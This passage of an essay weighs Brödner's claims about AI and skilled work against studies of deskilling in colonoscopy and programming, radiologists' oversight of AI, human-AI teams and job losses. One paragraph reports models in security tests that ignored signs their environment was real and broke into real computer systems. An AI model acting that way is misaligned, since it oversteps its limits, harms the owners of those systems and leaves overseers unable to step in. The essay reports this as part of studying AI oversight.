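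The most direct recent test comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

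That drop is worrying because a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI phase and 27.2 per cent after it. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 per cent of patients before the AI phase, 39.5 per cent during it and 36.3 per cent after it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

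The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, in which case it would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Their study could also have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six doctors and found instead that training with AI improved their later performance.

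People who have not yet learned a skill may be at greater risk. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors. Those questions matter most for oversight. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to it.

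Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the participants who had AI into six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and from 24 to 39 per cent in the other three. The participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a task of at most 35 minutes, so it offers little evidence about effects over a career. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience.

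*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. Immediately after the task, 85 per cent of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48 per cent of those with it. Somebody who cannot remember a program will find it harder to repair. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to AI raised students' scores on a later test taken without it. The gains came mainly from students who had asked for explanations. Those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Brödner's fear that people will fail to acquire the skill therefore seems justified when they hand over the whole task, but not every time they use AI.

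### Better results, unreliable overseers

The best evidence for allowing learned systems into skilled work comes from breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, so that one radiologist could read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, with no more false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

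This does not mean that the radiologists caught the software's mistakes. In a separate experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. In another experiment, ten British readers found a median of 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent with help from an AI that had missed those cancers. Both experiments contained far more errors than good software would make, so the exact figures do not apply in a clinic.

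Overall results can improve even when people are poor at catching the software's errors, because those errors are rare. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and the radiologist corrects 45.5 per cent of those, or about 23, leaving 27 errors. If the radiologist also overrules the software in just 23 of the 950 scans it got right, or 2.4 per cent, the benefit is gone, so an overseer also has to recognise when the software is right.

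Doctors seem to find it hard to oversee software that offers a whole diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors working through written cases had a median score of 76 per cent with the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial covered only six cases and did not establish why the doctors gained so little. One plausible explanation, from Sánchez, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it.

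Brödner wrote that the unpredictability of learned systems makes it practically impossible to use them interactively as tools. As a general claim this is wrong, since more than a billion people now use AI. Many of them can easily check the result by running a program or reading through a letter. He also expected workers to suffer lasting stress because they would be responsible for results they could not judge. He based this on a model of stress that researchers had tested on other computer-supported work, but he gave no measurements of people using learned systems. His concern remains reasonable for work in which checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

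The people overseeing a system can also be mistaken about its situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task, which made the incidents worse. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt at concealment. An overseer who relied on the original description of the test would have had no reason to step in.

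### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human overseers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Even on the original schedule, the duty would be only four months old, too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

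The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness alone will be enough. In one trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, doctors followed wrong advice about as readily when they believed it came from a human expert, so the weakness is apparently not specific to advice from machines.

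Brödner called for independent institutions to inspect learned systems, as they do other high-risk technology, rather than for a person to oversee each machine. He later called for public certification as well. The EU AI Act partly meets these demands by providing for official market surveillance, but providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

A failure in American hospitals supports his approach. Hundreds of them used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Even attentive doctors could not have calculated either figure, because they saw one patient at a time.

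An inspector could test the people along with the software. Airlines already do this with pilots, who regularly practise handling failures in a simulator. A hospital could have its doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI and count the adenomas they find, which is how the Polish researchers noticed the drop in detection.

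## Should AI be a tool for skilled workers or a replacement for them?

Brödner thinks that firms should build AI as a tool. In his 2017 paper *»Super-intelligent« Machine*, he contrasts artificial intelligence with intelligence amplification. Artificial intelligence, as he uses the term, aims to imitate people's working capacity and largely replace it. Intelligence amplification uses computers to extend what a person can do. He claims that amplification treats workers better and produces better results. The second claim depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the job, and in many jobs that has changed since 2017.

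### What a good tool requires

Brödner wants employers to design tasks that keep people competent and let them go on learning. The tools must suit the task, and users must be able to see how they work, control them and predict what they will do. People also need enough time to get used to the tools and to improve the work around them.

He sketches how this might look in a factory whose machines constantly send out data. He would give workers an assistance program rather than leave the data to programs that run the factory by themselves. With the assistance program, workers could simulate a change before making it, or notice that a machine will soon need maintenance. They could choose how much detail to see, from the state of a whole process down to the settings behind it. He also wants agreed rules about access to the data, which managers could otherwise use to watch everybody all the time.

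Brödner says that most of the success of computers has come from this kind of use. Spreadsheets and drawing programs support his claim. But computers also run payrolls and connect telephone calls without anyone choosing each step. He gives no figures for either kind of use.

### One program, two ways of working

Brödner lists "deep learning" among the techniques of replacement, but the same learned system can serve as a tool or a replacement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a plan mode in which it reads a program and proposes changes without making any. It can also require the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. If the user switches these checks off, it writes code, runs tests and corrects its mistakes until it considers the job done.

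Suppose a payroll program calculates overtime wrongly. A programmer can ask Claude Code to find the likely cause, read the lines it points to and decide how to repair them. The programmer can also tell it to fix the fault and come back later to a finished change. The same model can do both jobs, but the programmer has to understand the fault only in the first case. Brödner's contrast is therefore more about how a firm organises work than about which technology it buys.

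*Human augmentation, not replacement* (Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction, between working out a method and choosing the action. It argues that a machine can work out the method and still empower its user, as long as the user chooses what to do, but that a machine that makes the choice mechanises the person. Even quite simple technology can do this. *Robots That Look Like Us* (Dégallier Rochat, 2025) describes the handheld scanners in Amazon's warehouses, which direct a worker to the next item and count down the seconds left to fetch it.

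A weakness of the test is that a choice can be a formality. A programmer who approves two hundred edits without reading them has little control over the code, despite having chosen every action.

Firms may not want the tool even when they can buy it. Rethink Robotics sold a robot that production workers could easily reprogram, but it struggled to find customers. Dégallier Rochat reports that one of its former investors attributed this to customers wanting a cheap robot that would repeat one task. That is one investor's explanation, but it fits the slow spread of human-centred production in Brödner's field.

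### Kasparov and the laptop

Brödner claims that a skilled person with a suitable tool often does better than an automatic system, even one that outperforms the person alone. His one example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. According to Brödner, Kasparov later beat a comparably powerful computer with the help of a much simpler one.

The 2010 essay that Brödner cites contains no such game. Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Kasparov does not name the player. So Brödner has the wrong person, though the result supports his argument.

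The rest of the essay fits his theory less well, since a tool can evidently make expertise less valuable as well as extend it. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at directing the machines, which made up for a weaker understanding of chess. He had also tried the idea in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, because the machine cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

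Then the programs improved. In a similar open tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use computers, shows how little people could still add to the programs' play. Edwards (2023), who won the world championship in correspondence chess, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he once beat opponents with moves that the programs of the time missed. In one game, a book and the programs favoured castling, which would have kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending. He found a rook move that won.

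In the world championship final, Edwards won only two games, one of them through a clerical error. Against another finalist, he had a four-step plan to lure a pawn forward. After 37 moves, the pawn had advanced one square. The rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and Edwards judged that the next step would take longer than that, so he tried something else and drew the game.

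Draws alone do not prove that the human partner adds nothing, since two very strong sides would draw most of their games anyway. But the advantage Brödner took as a general lesson about people and tools lasted only until the programs got good enough.

### When does a person improve on the machine?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the general claim in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

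The average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better, and adding a person tended to do harm when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. This is probably because people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, whereas people who are worse at the task overrule it at the wrong times.

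Brödner could fairly object that most of these experiments gave people little time to learn the tool. Kasparov's amateurs suggest that a better way of working together can matter a great deal. Most of the experiments also asked people to make a decision. The combination had better results when people created something, such as a text, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure of a gain. All the experiments date from before mid-2023, so they cover few systems like today's.

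Newer comparisons show the same result for decisions, including the trial by Goh and colleagues, where GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who used it. Wang and colleagues compared professionals with AI agents on longer tasks, such as data analysis, writing and design, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). The agents were 88 per cent faster and cost at least 90 per cent less, but their work was worse and they sometimes invented data. People who used AI for single steps worked about 24 per cent faster than without it, while those who handed over whole tasks became about 18 per cent slower because they had to check and repair the results.

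That last comparison is good evidence for using AI as a tool, though people chose how to use it. The result also depends on how often the agents made mistakes, and agents have improved considerably since 2025. If their work needs fewer corrections, handing over the whole task could become faster.

### The case for tools

Some economists share Brödner's preference without relying on his theory of tacit knowledge. According to Dégallier Rochat's summary, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies choose the direction of technology. In their view, machines that imitate people concentrate money and power in a small elite, while machines that make workers more useful spread the gains. They and David Autor asked in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) how governments could encourage the second kind. They point out that the American tax system favours firms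 that buy equipment and software over firms that hire people. A firm may therefore automate a job that a person would do just as well.

Skilled workers also improve a process while they carry it out. At Toyota, any worker who notices a problem can stop the production line, and workers help redesign their own tasks. Dégallier Rochat credits this with helping the company quickly adapt early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although parts shortages forced it to cut production in late 2021. A firm that replaces such workers saves their wages but may lose the unplanned improvements they would have made.

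Some developers now also put human control first. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

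This is much less than Brödner asks for, because the code protects human authority over machines but not skilled work. An agent that stops on command can still do a machinist's entire job, and the person who can stop it may be a manager who has never used a lathe.

### The case for agents

Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, argues in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI will serve as a tool for people only temporarily, because once machines can do the whole job, firms that use them will undercut firms that keep people involved. Defenders of this view expect enormous gains, because the production of goods and services would no longer be limited by the number of available workers.

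Simple arithmetic shows how a person becomes the bottleneck. If h is the share of a job that a person must still do, and a machine does the rest k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person spends one hour of a ten-hour job checking the result, h is 0.1. A machine that is 60 times faster does the other nine hours of work in nine minutes, which makes the whole job 8.7 times faster. A machine 600 times faster raises that only to 9.9. However fast the machine is, the speed-up stays below 10 unless someone shortens or removes the check.

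Whether to remove the human check on an AI agent's work depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 jobs, and a skilled worker who spends an hour checking each job catches half of these mistakes. Preventing one mistake then takes 100 hours of checking. At 60 euros an hour, that costs 6,000 euros, so the check pays only if a mistake does more damage than that. If the agent's error rate falls by half, the threshold rises to 12,000 euros. Better agents therefore make the check harder to justify, even for a company that has nothing against skilled workers.

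This is a strong argument for tasks where mistakes do little damage or automatic tests can catch them. It is weaker where one fault could recur across thousands of jobs, because the calculation treats mistakes as separate events. It also leaves out what people learn by checking, knowledge a firm will need when someone has to take over. Cheaper production also does not determine who receives the gains, which is the economists' main concern. But Brödner's claim that replacement wastes resources no longer holds in general. Replacement will be cheaper for many tasks, and anyone who wants to keep people in charge of them will need reasons other than efficiency.

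### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brödner explains this by saying that computers raise productivity only if a firm also reorganises the work and gives people time to learn. As evidence he cites large differences between firms that used similar software in similar markets. He also quotes a 2008 article by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, who wrote that firms must typically make "large complementary investments" in areas such as organisation and skills.

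His explanation has held up better than his description of the facts. He calls the effect of computers on the wider economy minimal, but the article he quotes examines the recovery of American productivity growth after 1995 and attributes much of that recovery to information technology. The gains came late, as one would expect if firms first had to reorganise.

AI seems to follow a similar pattern. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026). They estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent, with no fall in employment in the short run. Firms that also invested in software, data and staff training gained more.

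Productive firms may be quicker to buy AI, so the researchers matched European firms with similar American ones and used the Americans' adoption of AI to predict the Europeans'. This makes it more plausible that AI caused the gain, provided that nothing else the matched firms have in common explains it. The finding about training is weaker, because well-managed firms may both train their staff and use AI well. Few firms had agents that could do a whole job at the time, so the data provide little evidence about them. Firms using such agents might need to train staff less, but they would still have to reorganise around them.

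### Who has lost work so far?

Brödner recalls that the first two waves brought predictions of lasting mass unemployment, which did not come true. Car assembly shows why such forecasts fail. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* notes that a well-known 2013 forecast gave this work a 98 per cent probability of automation. Yet the number of assembly workers in the German car industry rose from 113,100 in 1999 to 169,800 in 2018. Each task was repetitive, but manufacturers kept adding models and variants, and robots handled so many different parts poorly.

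The same source shows how this protection can disappear. At Volkswagen's factory in Zwickau, the automated share of assembly rose from 12 to 30 per cent when the plant switched to electric cars, which have a simpler powertrain. Past forecasts failed when machines could do far less than they can today, so their failure is only modest evidence about the next ten years.

The evidence from 2026 shows no mass unemployment, but it gives some cause for concern about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at some employers cannot easily explain the gap. It also found that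 the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to support their own work, which fits Brödner's contrast well. But occupations were not exposed to AI at random, and the exposed jobs may differ in other ways, such as in how much firms had overhired during the pandemic.

French data show a similar but milder pattern. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms may be using AI in place of beginners, or they may be holding off on hiring because they expect to need fewer people. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, so the timing alone doesn't distinguish their effect from AI's. If firms do stop hiring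 beginners, they will eventually run short of the experienced people whom Brödner wants to put in charge.

The fall in call-centre employment extends beyond beginners. The workforce-data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide employment in the sector is 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These figures cannot show how many of the jobs would have disappeared without chatbots, for instance because customers prefer websites to telephones.

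Even the kind of tool Brödner recommends could have caused some of this decline. The customer-support assistant only made suggestions, but if agents resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Whether the other 13 keep their jobs depends on whether customers ask for more support when it becomes cheaper, and on what the employer does with the savings.
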